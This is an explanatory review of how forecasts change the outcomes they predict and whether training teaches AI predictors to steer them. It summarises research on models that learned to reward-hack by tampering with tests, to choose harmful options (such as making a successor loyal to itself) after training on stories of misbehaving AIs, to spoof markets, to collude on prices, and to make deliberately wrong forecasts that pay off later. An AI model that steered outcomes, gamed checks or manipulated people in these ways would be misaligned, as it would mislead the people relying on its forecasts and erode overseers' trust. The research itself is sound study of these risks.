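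First-year data are therefore almost useless for telling the two curves apart. To separate them by two standard errors, the agency would need about 480,000 towns in each group at one year, but only about 570 at ten. Measuring at both five and ten years would be better still, because lasting influence grows over that period while fading influence shrinks.

The agency would also need some towns that received the forecast only once, to find out whether repetition matters, and some whose forecasts it kept secret. Levmore suggests measuring predictors' skill with sealed predictions in a "black box", so that nobody can react to them. Comparing outcomes under sealed and published forecasts would also show how much influence the published ones have. A fixed cutoff could sometimes replace the random assignment. If a school gives tutors only to students with a forecast below 60 percent, researchers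 could compare students just below the line with students just above it, and check both groups again after five and ten years.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording how people responded. Such a data set would cover only the models that had been tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers therefore invent the reactions in their experiments, often adding them to real data, and so also decide how quickly the reactions fade.

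Old forecasts are a poor substitute. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found that most historical forecasting exercises offer no baseline for judging how hard the questions were, and that very few studies allow confident conclusions about what made forecasts accurate. Old forecasts would be even less help in finding out what effects they had, because nobody chose at random which ones to publish.

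Izzo and colleagues' approach might shorten the wait. If influence lasts as in the worked example, it grows by 0.08 in the second year and 0.064 in the third, so each increase is 80 percent of the one before. In the fading version, the increases are 0.056 and 0.032, so the third year's is 57 percent of the second's. Researchers with very large samples could tell these patterns apart after three years. They would then have to assume that people will react in year ten by the same rule as in year three, the kind of assumption Lucas and Soros both warned against.

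## How much forecasts have changed outcomes in practice

Researchers have measured the influence of forecasts in settings where the delay between forecast and outcome ranges from milliseconds in financial markets to decades in the chip industry. Randomized experiments give the best evidence, and most of them cover short delays.

### Milliseconds to days: financial markets

Soros argued that markets react to themselves but never said how much. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, made what they believed was the first numerical estimate. They studied a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and recorded every change in its mid-price, the point halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

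Their model, called a Hawkes process, also describes earthquakes. Some price changes come from outside the market, for example because of news. Each change then temporarily makes further changes more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely:

rate of price changes now = μ + the sum of φ(time since each earlier change)

Here μ is the rate of changes from outside, and φ is how much an earlier change still adds to the rate. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further changes that one change directly triggers. If n is 0.7, a change from outside triggers 0.7 others on average, those trigger 0.49, and so on, for a total of 2.33. Including the original change, that makes 3.33 changes, of which 70 percent are reactions to earlier ones. The share of reactions equals n whenever n is below 1. At n = 1, which physicists call the critical point, activity could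 keep itself going without any changes from outside.

Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 to 2010. They linked the rise to automated trading. The estimate hardly changed on 27 April 2010, when prices fell sharply after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but it rose from 0.72 to 0.95 in the "flash crash" of 6 May, when one large order set off rapid automated selling.

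Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found no rise at all. They fitted the model to two months of data at a time and let the effect of a price change fade much more slowly. Their estimate of n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. In the simplest version of their model, the share of reactions that arrive within time t is

1 − (τ/t)^0.15,

where τ is the shortest reaction time. If τ is one second, about 68 percent of reactions arrive within 30 minutes. If τ is a hundredth of a second, 84 percent do. So when traders get faster, an estimate from 30-minute windows goes up even if the total amount of reaction stays the same. To check this, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which n was always 1 and only the shortest reaction time changed, then analysed them with Filimonov and Sornette's method. The method gave a ratio below 1 that rose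 steadily, much like the published one.

This formula is one of the few estimates of how a reaction builds up over time. The total keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in time brings only about 29 percent of the remaining reactions.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long windows cause an error in the opposite direction. A simpler estimator shows why. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, proposed counting the price changes in many windows and calculating

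n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

They again got a value of 1. If price changes arrive independently at a constant rate, the mean equals the variance and the formula correctly gives zero. But suppose no price change ever triggers another, and half the windows are quiet, averaging 50 changes, while the other half are busy, averaging 150. The mean is 100, the variance is 2,600, and the formula gives 0.8, though the true value is zero. Filimonov and Sornette got the same kind of error from the full model, which gave a ratio near 1 for simulated data whose true ratio was zero.

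Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, dealt with this by letting the rate of outside events vary within and between days. For the S&P 500 contract and the euro–dollar exchange rate, the estimate of n then depended little on the length of the window and was usually well below 1. Treating the outside rate as constant made little difference in windows of up to two hours, but could raise the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days. Sornette was a party to the dispute, but this analysis addresses the problem directly and gives good reason to doubt that n is 1.

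The data feed can also make it look as if reactions occurred when they didn't. American shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central processor combines their quotes, which arrive at slightly different times. When a share's mid-price rises by one cent, the feed therefore often records two half-cent rises less than a millisecond apart, and the model treats the second as a reaction to the first. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examined eight heavily traded shares over 14 months and found that about half of the recorded changes were brief intermediate prices of this sort. They made reactions within one second look about three times as strong as they were. In the cleaned data, most reactions came between 10 milliseconds and 30 seconds after the change that triggered them. Lee recommends reporting only the reactions within one and ten seconds, because the total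 still depends on the analyst's assumptions about outside events.

Estimates also depend on what researchers count. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) attributes about 95 percent of orders in an intraday power market to earlier orders. *A sparsity test for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2024) gives a ratio of only about 0.45 for price changes in German evening and night-time power. Both could be right, because a trader who splits one large purchase into 100 small orders adds 99 apparent reactions when researchers count orders, but may add few or none when they count price changes.

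These numbers measure how well past activity predicts more activity, which Lee notes is not a causal effect. None of them is an estimate of α, the slope of the response function. Some of the apparent reactions to past activity may be responses to news that the researchers' database missed, a possibility that *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) raises for large price jumps. The estimates make it plausible that markets react strongly to their own activity within seconds, but they don't show what would happen to a price if a forecaster published a different number.

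### Seconds: search results

A search engine predicts which page a user wants and puts it at the top, and the user clicks a few seconds later. Some users click the top result because it is the best one, and others because it is at the top. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) separated these two causes with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them. They collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months.

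Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. The page and the search were the same in both cases, so the position must have caused the difference. The effect on Bing was larger, but participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

The researchers designed the experiment with the European Commission's 2017 case against Google in mind. The Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison services down the search results, often by several places, while showing Google's own in eye-catching boxes. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the first result lost 66 percent of its clicks. They treat their figures as a lower bound on Google's performative power, Hardt and colleagues' measure of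 a firm's influence, because Google could also make changes they did not test.

This is probably the cleanest measurement of a predictive system's influence in the literature, but it covers only effects within a single search. If Google put worse pages first for a year, some users might learn to scroll down and others might switch to another search engine. Either response would reduce the effect, but the experiment can't detect them because it rearranges results separately for each search.

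### Weeks: election forecasts

Before the 2016 US presidential election, several news organizations published estimates of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning, most of them well above 70 percent. After she lost, people asked whether some of her supporters had stayed home because of these forecasts.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested parts of this explanation in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In one experiment, they showed people a forecast for an invented race, either as an expected share of the vote or as a chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about who would win, and many confused the two kinds of number. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which they could pay a small sum to vote for their team and earned money if it won. They voted less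 often when the forecast gave one side a much better chance of winning, but forecasts of vote share had no clear effect.

The game took minutes, so it is weak evidence about whether people still act on a forecast several weeks after reading it. Players also had only money at stake, while many citizens vote out of duty or habit. In Westwood and colleagues' survey data on real elections, people who expected a clear winner were less likely to report having voted. But people who care little about politics may be more likely both to expect a clear winner and to stay at home.

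A fall in turnout also does not necessarily change the result. Suppose 52 percent of citizens support Smith, 48 percent support Jones, and 60 percent of each group vote. If a forecast of an easy win for Smith lowers turnout to 58 percent among Smith's supporters only, Smith's share of the vote falls to 51.2 percent. If it lowers turnout equally in both groups, Smith still gets 52 percent. To estimate the forecast's influence on who wins, researchers would need to know how much more it lowers turnout on one side than the other, which is a much smaller quantity than the fall in turnout.

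### Months to years: schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted whether pupils in grades 6 to 9 would graduate from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of their pupils, each labelled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023). The outcome came roughly three to seven years later, one of the longest delays for which researchers have good data on individual forecasts.

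In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system using nearly a decade of records. They compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff between two labels, who were therefore almost identical on average apart from the label. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

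The weak result may have more to do with what schools did than with how long the pupils took to graduate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. If nobody acts on a red label, it can't change whether a pupil graduates, however near or far off graduation is. The comparison also covers only pupils near a dividing line, and a label might have a larger or smaller effect on pupils at much higher risk.

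Other schools have had clearer results over shorter periods. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. These forecasts were self-defeating, as the schools intended. But absence and course failure can be measured within a school year, and a pupil who attends more often this year may still fail to graduate. The trial tested a whole programme, including the schools' help for pupils at risk, so we can't tell from it how much the forecasts alone contributed.

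Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as well by selecting schools and districts instead of individual pupils, because a pupil's surroundings largely determine the risk of dropping out. If so, accurate forecasts for individuals would make little difference even if schools used them conscientiously, since the state could have found most of the same pupils without them.

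### Months to years: medicine

The best-known recent work in medicine is *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025). It proves that when doctors choose treatments using a model that predicts how long patients will live, the predictions can be self-fulfilling and harm patients, yet the model can still appear to work well afterwards. The paper does not measure how common this is.

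Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with a certain cancer. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 60 percent of them survive a year. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40 percent of them survive a year. A model learns these figures correctly, and the hospital decides to spare patients the treatment if their predicted chance of surviving the year is below 50 percent. But radiotherapy helps most against fast-growing tumours, and without it only 10 percent of those patients survive the year, so the hospital's use of the forecast leads to 30 more deaths in every 100 of them.

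Hospitals often judge a model by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, that chance rises from 60 percent before the change to 77 percent after it. A calibration check would show that the model predicts 40 percent survival when only 10 percent survive. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but it would then predict 10 percent, which is exactly right as long as the hospital keeps withholding the treatment.

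Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts, which makes it useless for choosing treatments. This result applies to the mortality forecasts that Fybish and Susnjak describe, where doctors withdraw life support from patients with a poor prognosis. To measure the effect of these forecasts directly, a hospital would have to continue treating some of these patients, chosen at random. Many doctors and families would refuse, so it is unclear how many patients die because of a forecast.

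### Decades: Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that it would keep doubling at that rate and reach about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept to roughly that pace for decades.

Moore's law is a popular example of a self-fulfilling forecast because the industry planned around it. From the 1990s until 2016, industry associations published roadmaps that set out what chips would need in each of the next 15 years or so. A chipmaker can't use a new generation of machines until suppliers have developed the right materials, and suppliers won't develop them unless they expect customers. If everyone believes the forecast, these firms can all aim for the same date. Each firm also had reason to fear falling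 behind the forecast while its rivals kept up.

This is a convincing account of how a forecast could influence an industry for decades, but nobody can compare that industry with one that had no Moore's law. The doubling began before Moore described it, so his forecast can't have caused the early part of the trend, and demand for cheaper computing might have kept the rest going. In 1975 Moore also lowered his forecast from doubling every year to doubling every two years, which suggests that firms couldn't achieve whatever pace they all expected. Doubling every year for another decade would have multiplied the number of components by about 1,000, whereas doubling every two years multiplied it by 32.

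Choosing Moore's law as an example also introduces selection bias. People remember it because it came true for so long, and have mostly forgotten the other forecasts engineers made in 1965. Even if Moore's law sped up progress in chips, we would still not know how much influence a typical forecast has after thirty years.

### Forecasts about AI that become training text

People have published many predictions that AI systems will deceive their developers or resist being shut down. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including these predictions, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. A prediction would typically take months to years to have any such effect.

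Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful option, and asked what it would do. In one situation, the harmful option was to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

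| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the harmful share by 36 points, while stories about badly behaved AIs raised it by only six, and didn't raise it at all in situations the added documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much of the six-point rise might be due to chance, though chance is much less likely to explain the 36-point drop.

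Most developers train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this and instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the harmful option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The version trained on text about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it. In this experiment, extra predictions of misbehaviour were slightly self-fulfilling before the further training and self-defeating after it.

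In a related 2025 experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that discussed whether Anthropic's models tend to get high scores by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check their code. The documents did not show how to cheat. Documents claiming that the models tend to cheat made the trained model more likely to do so, but further training of the usual kind removed the most serious forms of cheating.

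These results don't show that an individual forecast about AI has much influence. Tice and colleagues added millions of documents, with nearly 3,000 of each kind for every situation they covered. The filter removed about 9 percent of the ordinary training text, including fiction and neutral discussion, so predictions alone don't account for the gap between the first two rows. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over hours or days. Most importantly, predictions of misbehaviour also reach people, and the experiments measured only their effect on models. If a warning makes a model slightly more likely to deceive its developers but makes the developers much more likely to test for deception, the warning is self-defeating overall.

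The timing of the added text gives some evidence about the effect of delay, though the delay is measured in training steps rather than years. Before the further training, documents had more effect if they came near the end of pretraining. Half a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) about well-behaved AIs in the last 1 percent of training worked about as well as roughly ten times as many spread throughout. Earlier text seems to lose some of its influence, as a forecast might once people have had time to forget it.

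### Delay and influence

These results don't show how a forecast's influence depends on delay, because the cases differ in other ways too. Google's rankings have a strong effect within seconds, Wisconsin's labels had little or none after several years, and Moore's law could suggest that influence grows again over decades. But a search engine decides what its users see first, whereas teachers in Wisconsin could ignore the labels, and this difference would matter even if both outcomes came after the same delay. There is also no common scale for comparing lost clicks, extra graduates and components on a chip.

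As the delay between forecast and outcome grows, the evidence clearly gets worse, but it is much less clear that the forecast's influence declines. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could randomize tens of thousands of searches in five months. In Wisconsin, a decade of data is still not enough to distinguish a modest benefit from none, and for Moore's law there is only one history to study. Forecasts could therefore often have small effects on distant outcomes without anyone having detected them.

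Wisconsin's system could help separate the effect of delay from these other differences, because it scored pupils in several grades for the same eventual outcome. Researchers could compare the effect of a red label in grade 6 with the effect of one in grade 9. They would have to account for the new labels pupils received between those grades, and they would need far more pupils near the dividing lines than they would to estimate a single average effect.

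Developers of automated systems could run such tests more cheaply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different groups of cases fixed predictions for a while, then swapping the predictions and checking whether the kinds of cases that arrive change too. In the paper's simulations, longer periods between swaps made influence easier to detect, but only because the researchers had programmed the influence to build up over time.

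## Does training make a predictor use its influence?

A score can reward a predictor for influencing outcomes even if the predictor never learns to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to behave that way more often than by chance, and "hidden" if it would not. It is "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way.

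In the bank example, where the honest forecast is 60 percent and the influence is 0.4, a forecast of 80 percent scores best, so there is an incentive to exaggerate. If developers train a forecaster only on old bank failures, it will never encounter this incentive, however long they train it, because its forecasts cannot affect those failures. Training on live, published forecasts might expose it to the incentive, but it would still not learn to exaggerate if it never happened to forecast above 60 percent.

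### A wrong forecast that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, with squared error as its loss. Both numbers average zero, so the honest forecast is zero for each. But whenever the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round.

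Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero for both has an average loss of 2 per round. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25 on that number instead of 1, but no loss on the first. The deliberately wrong forecast therefore reduces the total loss from 2 to about 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent moves each forecast slightly towards the number that just came up. On average this pulls both forecasts to zero, and the adjustment doesn't depend on how a forecast affects the next round. Learners trained this way almost never exploited that effect.

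The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. If one learner's second forecast drifts above 0.5 by chance, its loss falls and the method copies it. With large populations and frequent selection, learners often ended up with the wrong forecast. The loss function stayed the same, and each learner still used gradient descent between selections.

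The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and adds a whole point to its next reward. Always cooperating therefore earns half a point more per round than always defecting. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the agent should defect. (Cooperation here stands for accepting a worse score now in order to influence a later one, which is what the researchers want to avoid.)

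Population-based training often produced cooperation in this test, even when it scored agents on a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. This means training can reward slow effects even when the scoring window is short. For example, suppose a lender has used each of its models on a separate group of borrowers for two years. If it compares the models on last month's defaults, the comparison can reward two years of influence on those borrowers.

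Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in 3 of 5 runs, with agents cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that mostly cooperates gets a higher reward from a single defection, but when it starts defecting regularly its rewards drop, and it goes back to cooperating. In a larger set of experiments, 10 of 30 runs failed. All of these runs started from a cooperative state and an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without help of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. So Q-learning can reveal the incentive by accident, but these runs are weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

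### Context swapping and the news simulation

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner accepts a loss to make the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, although with 10 agents and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

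The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender predicts which article a user will click and puts its choice at the top. When a user sees an article, all users of that type become more interested in similar articles, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender can become more accurate by learning what users want, or by changing their interests and driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

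The researchers built this simulation so that users drift whatever the training method. Population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but also made the audience and its interests change faster. Between recommenders of equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60 percent accuracy, and less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors can detect the incentive. The threshold is hard to interpret, though, because drift makes users easier to predict, so high accuracy may partly result from drift.

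Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here. The copies of the site had developed different audiences, so a recommender that suited one could work badly for the next. The same problem would probably affect real forecasters rotated between countries, since countries also differ from one another.

### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four routes to unintended steering: internal search among possible forecasts, selection outside gradient descent, generalisation from historical data, and training that does not use gradients at all. Krueger and colleagues' experiments are evidence for selection. They provide little evidence about internal search because their learners were far too simple to reason about their own forecasts. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could search among possible forecasts in that text. Whether current training encourages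 this depends on which questions developers use and how they turn outcomes into rewards.

### Most AI forecasters train on events that have already happened

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. The model tries out answers, and training reinforces those that score well. Nearly all of the groups used questions that had already resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) had a training set of 5,120 questions, each with news from before a cutoff date, and the events had all resolved before training began. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a model trained on about 10,000 questions whose answers the developers knew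 and the model did not. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* generated its questions from news about past events.

For such questions, the influence α is zero, because a forecast made in training about a 2025 election cannot change who won it. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes as "independent of the model", which is true of their data but would not be true of a widely read forecast of next year's election. They say they are exploring feedback loops after deployment, but they have not evaluated any.

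A model trained on past events cannot influence them, even if it has search tools. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the answer. The model could search the web, read pages and look up economic data, and filters were meant to remove everything published after the forecast date. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had its model forecast 1,028 resolved events, most of them on several dates, and also let it run code. Both models learned to find better evidence about events that were already settled.

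AlphaBet's training scores the forecast for each date separately, so an early forecast gets no credit for making a later one more accurate. Ye and colleagues leave adding such credit to future work. It would be harmless in training on resolved events, but on live events it could recreate the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' test to make a bad forecast now because it makes the next one easier.

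Current training mostly hides the incentive to steer outcomes, mainly because developers train on settled events to avoid waiting for answers. Hudson's generalisation route remains possible, since scores on those events can't show how a model will behave once its forecasts have effects.

### Live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. Each evening the system collects up to 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84 or 85 degrees. The model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts per question. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the answers the following evening, and uses the quadratic score as the reward. Three small models improved over eight days of training.

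This removes the guarantee that α is zero, but it is probably still close. The system only stores the forecasts until it scores them, so depositors and voters have nothing to react to, and one day is very little time to react anyway. Han and colleagues also discard the questions that had no answer available at the scheduled time, about 36 percent of the total, which shortens the effective horizon further.

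If a developer did publish the forecasts, whether training rewarded steering would depend on how the training method scores them. Han et al., Afifi et al., Turtel et al. and Ye et al. all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score, and reinforces the forecasts that scored above average. All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome.

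The table compares forecasts of 60 and 80 percent for the bank, where the honest forecast is 60 percent and the influence is 0.4. In the first two rows, the developer publishes each forecast about a different bank. In the last two, both forecasts are about one bank, and the developer publishes their average, 70 percent.

| Arrangement | Forecast | True probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
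| Separate banks | 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| Separate banks | 80% | 68% | −0.232 |
| One shared bank | 60% | 64% | −0.232 |
| One shared bank | 80% | 64% | −0.256 |

With separate banks, the exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes its own bank more predictable. With a shared bank, both forecasts benefit equally from the more predictable outcome, so the benefit cancels when training subtracts the average. Only the error penalty is left, so the honest forecast scores better. Training with a shared bank therefore pushes forecasts towards a fixed point, even though it tries out different forecasts and reinforces the best.

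The same applies when a company chooses between finished models. Testing them on the same questions removes most of the advantage of exaggerating, but comparing their records with different customers does not.

The protection disappears if developers subtract something other than the score of forecasts on the same event. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead subtract a learned estimate of the model's usual score. If the developer publishes one forecast per bank, such a method will tend to reinforce a forecast of 80 percent over one of 60 percent. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average leaves the direction of training unchanged on average, but their proof assumes that the outcome is independent of the forecasts. When forecasts influence the outcome, subtracting the group average improves the direction of training.

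### Tools that act on the world

Sharing an outcome gives much less protection if the model can do more than forecast. Suppose a model makes four attempts to forecast a bank run, and in one it sends depositors a message that raises the chance of a run to 95 percent. That attempt forecasts 95 percent, while the other three are made without information about the message and forecast 60 percent. The attempt that sent the message has no error penalty, and each of the others has a penalty of 0.1225. Training would reinforce sending the message, because doing so gave one attempt information that the others lacked.

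Han et al. and Afifi et al. give their models tools that only retrieve information, so the models could not use them to influence outcomes. The risk would come from a general-purpose agent that can send email or place trades and also earns a reward for accurate forecasts. Such an agent could influence an outcome much more directly than by publishing a forecast, even over short horizons.

### Rewards that ignore the outcome

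Developers can also leave outcomes out of the reward altogether. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DeepForecaster on live-style research tasks. Another language model, which had no access to the outcomes, supplied the reward by grading DeepForecaster's reasoning. It checked, for example, whether the searches were relevant, whether the evidence was reliable, and whether each change in probability had a good reason.

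The researchers did this for practical reasons, not for safety. Outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive, and they are a noisy measure of reasoning. In 150 forecasting attempts by leading models that the researchers examined, those with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.147 on 126 live Polymarket questions (lower is better), which was better than several much larger models but worse than the market's own 0.134.

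A reward like this comes close to consequence-invariant training, because the model gets no reward for making a forecast come true. It could also be used for ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years for the outcomes. But it rewards the model for impressing the grader, so the forecasts can be only as good as the grader's idea of sound reasoning.

### Trading profits

A trader's reward depends on prices, and its own orders can move them. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) trained an agent only to maximize profit in a simulated stock market. The agent discovered spoofing by itself and settled on it as the best strategy. Spoofers place orders they do not intend to fill, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand and move the price. When Byrd added a penalty based on a spoofing detector, the agent stopped spoofing and stayed profitable, though it earned less than it could have by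 spoofing.

Byrd's agent clearly found and pursued an incentive to influence other people's beliefs. A forecaster paid in trading profits would have a similar incentive, though Byrd's agent was not itself a forecaster. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) cites several projects that use reinforcement learning to improve language models as traders. Whether such training exposes a model to this incentive depends largely on whether other traders in the market can respond to it. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests trading agents by replaying recorded order books and trades, so other traders cannot respond to anything the agent does. Training on such replays would not expose an agent to the incentive, and neither does training on resolved questions.

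The best recent evidence on when language models learn to use their influence comes from Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They trained small models to set prices against a rival and varied whether training credited a price with later profits, which depend on how the rival responds. One model had 0.6 billion parameters and faced a rival that kept undercutting it. With credit for later profits, it learned to match the rival's cuts, and two copies of it then earned almost as much as a monopoly, at 96 percent of the way up from competitive profits. With credit for current profits only, two copies got 8 percent of the way. (These figures come from a single run of each kind, and results varied between runs.)

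The models did not learn every strategy that would have benefited them. A price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting, but the models hardly ever tried one and so never learned to use it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to start a price war was revealed but not pursued. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they used them mostly in situations like the forced ones.

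This suggests that training would teach some kinds of steering much more readily than others. A model that samples forecasts around 60 percent will sometimes output 65 percent, so training can easily reinforce a mild exaggeration. The model is much less likely to produce by chance a plan that needs many coordinated forecasts over several years, all but the last of which lower its score. More capable models might instead find such a plan through the internal search Hudson describes.

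### Has anyone tested for steering?

No one seems to have published a test of whether a language model trained to forecast real events steers them. The papers on AI forecasters measure accuracy and calibration, and a forecaster that steers events can do well on both. However, Hudson reports that predictors in a toy environment learned to manipulate a decision-maker when training rewarded them for doing so.

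With few resources, researchers could train a language model on published forecasts of bank runs, using simulated depositors whose response function they know, and see whether it settles near the honest forecast of 60 percent or the best-scoring forecast of 80 percent. An honest forecaster should also take publication into account, so it would not be enough to tell the model that a forecast is public and see whether its answer changes. The researchers could then repeat the training with separate and shared outcomes, or with depositors who take ten rounds to react instead of one. Varying the delay would show whether models learn to use slow effects as readily as fast ones, which can't be tested with questions that resolve the next day.

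### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a self-model

Some people have proposed making a predictor safe by keeping it unaware of itself, so that it can't plan around its own effects. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a post from 2019 or earlier about an imaginary predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, argues that this is not enough.

In the simplest case, a predictor is used repeatedly and treats the latest published forecast as another fact about the world, with no information about where it came from. Its operators ask it about the bank with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, publish the answer, and ask again. The answers then drift towards 10 or 90 percent, as the newspaper's forecasts did. This only requires the predictor to model how depositors respond to forecasts. Two predictors that take each other's forecasts as input could reach a fixed point in the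 same way, even if neither models its own existence.

A predictor may also reach a fixed point in a single answer if it treats another predictor as very accurate. Suppose predictor A expects depositors to consult predictor B, and A works by generating possible courses of events and discarding implausible ones. In one version, B announces 30 percent, but the chance of a run after that announcement is about 25 percent. B would be wrong, which is implausible, so A revises the version. Only versions in which B announces 10, 60 or 90 percent survive, because those forecasts would be correct. In the comments, the post's author says the search might not always end this way, because fixing one part of a story can make another part less plausible, but still expects a good search to tend towards fixed points.

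The post suggests asking the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its forecasts and those of all other very accurate predictors. The answer then can't affect the outcome it describes, but, as Heitzig objected to a similar proposal, it describes a world in which nobody reads it.

None of this is steering, because the predictor does not choose forecasts for their effects. It does not exaggerate, and it has no preference between 10 and 90 percent. The depositors may still be no better off than if it did steer, because where the forecasts settle depends on where they happened to start.

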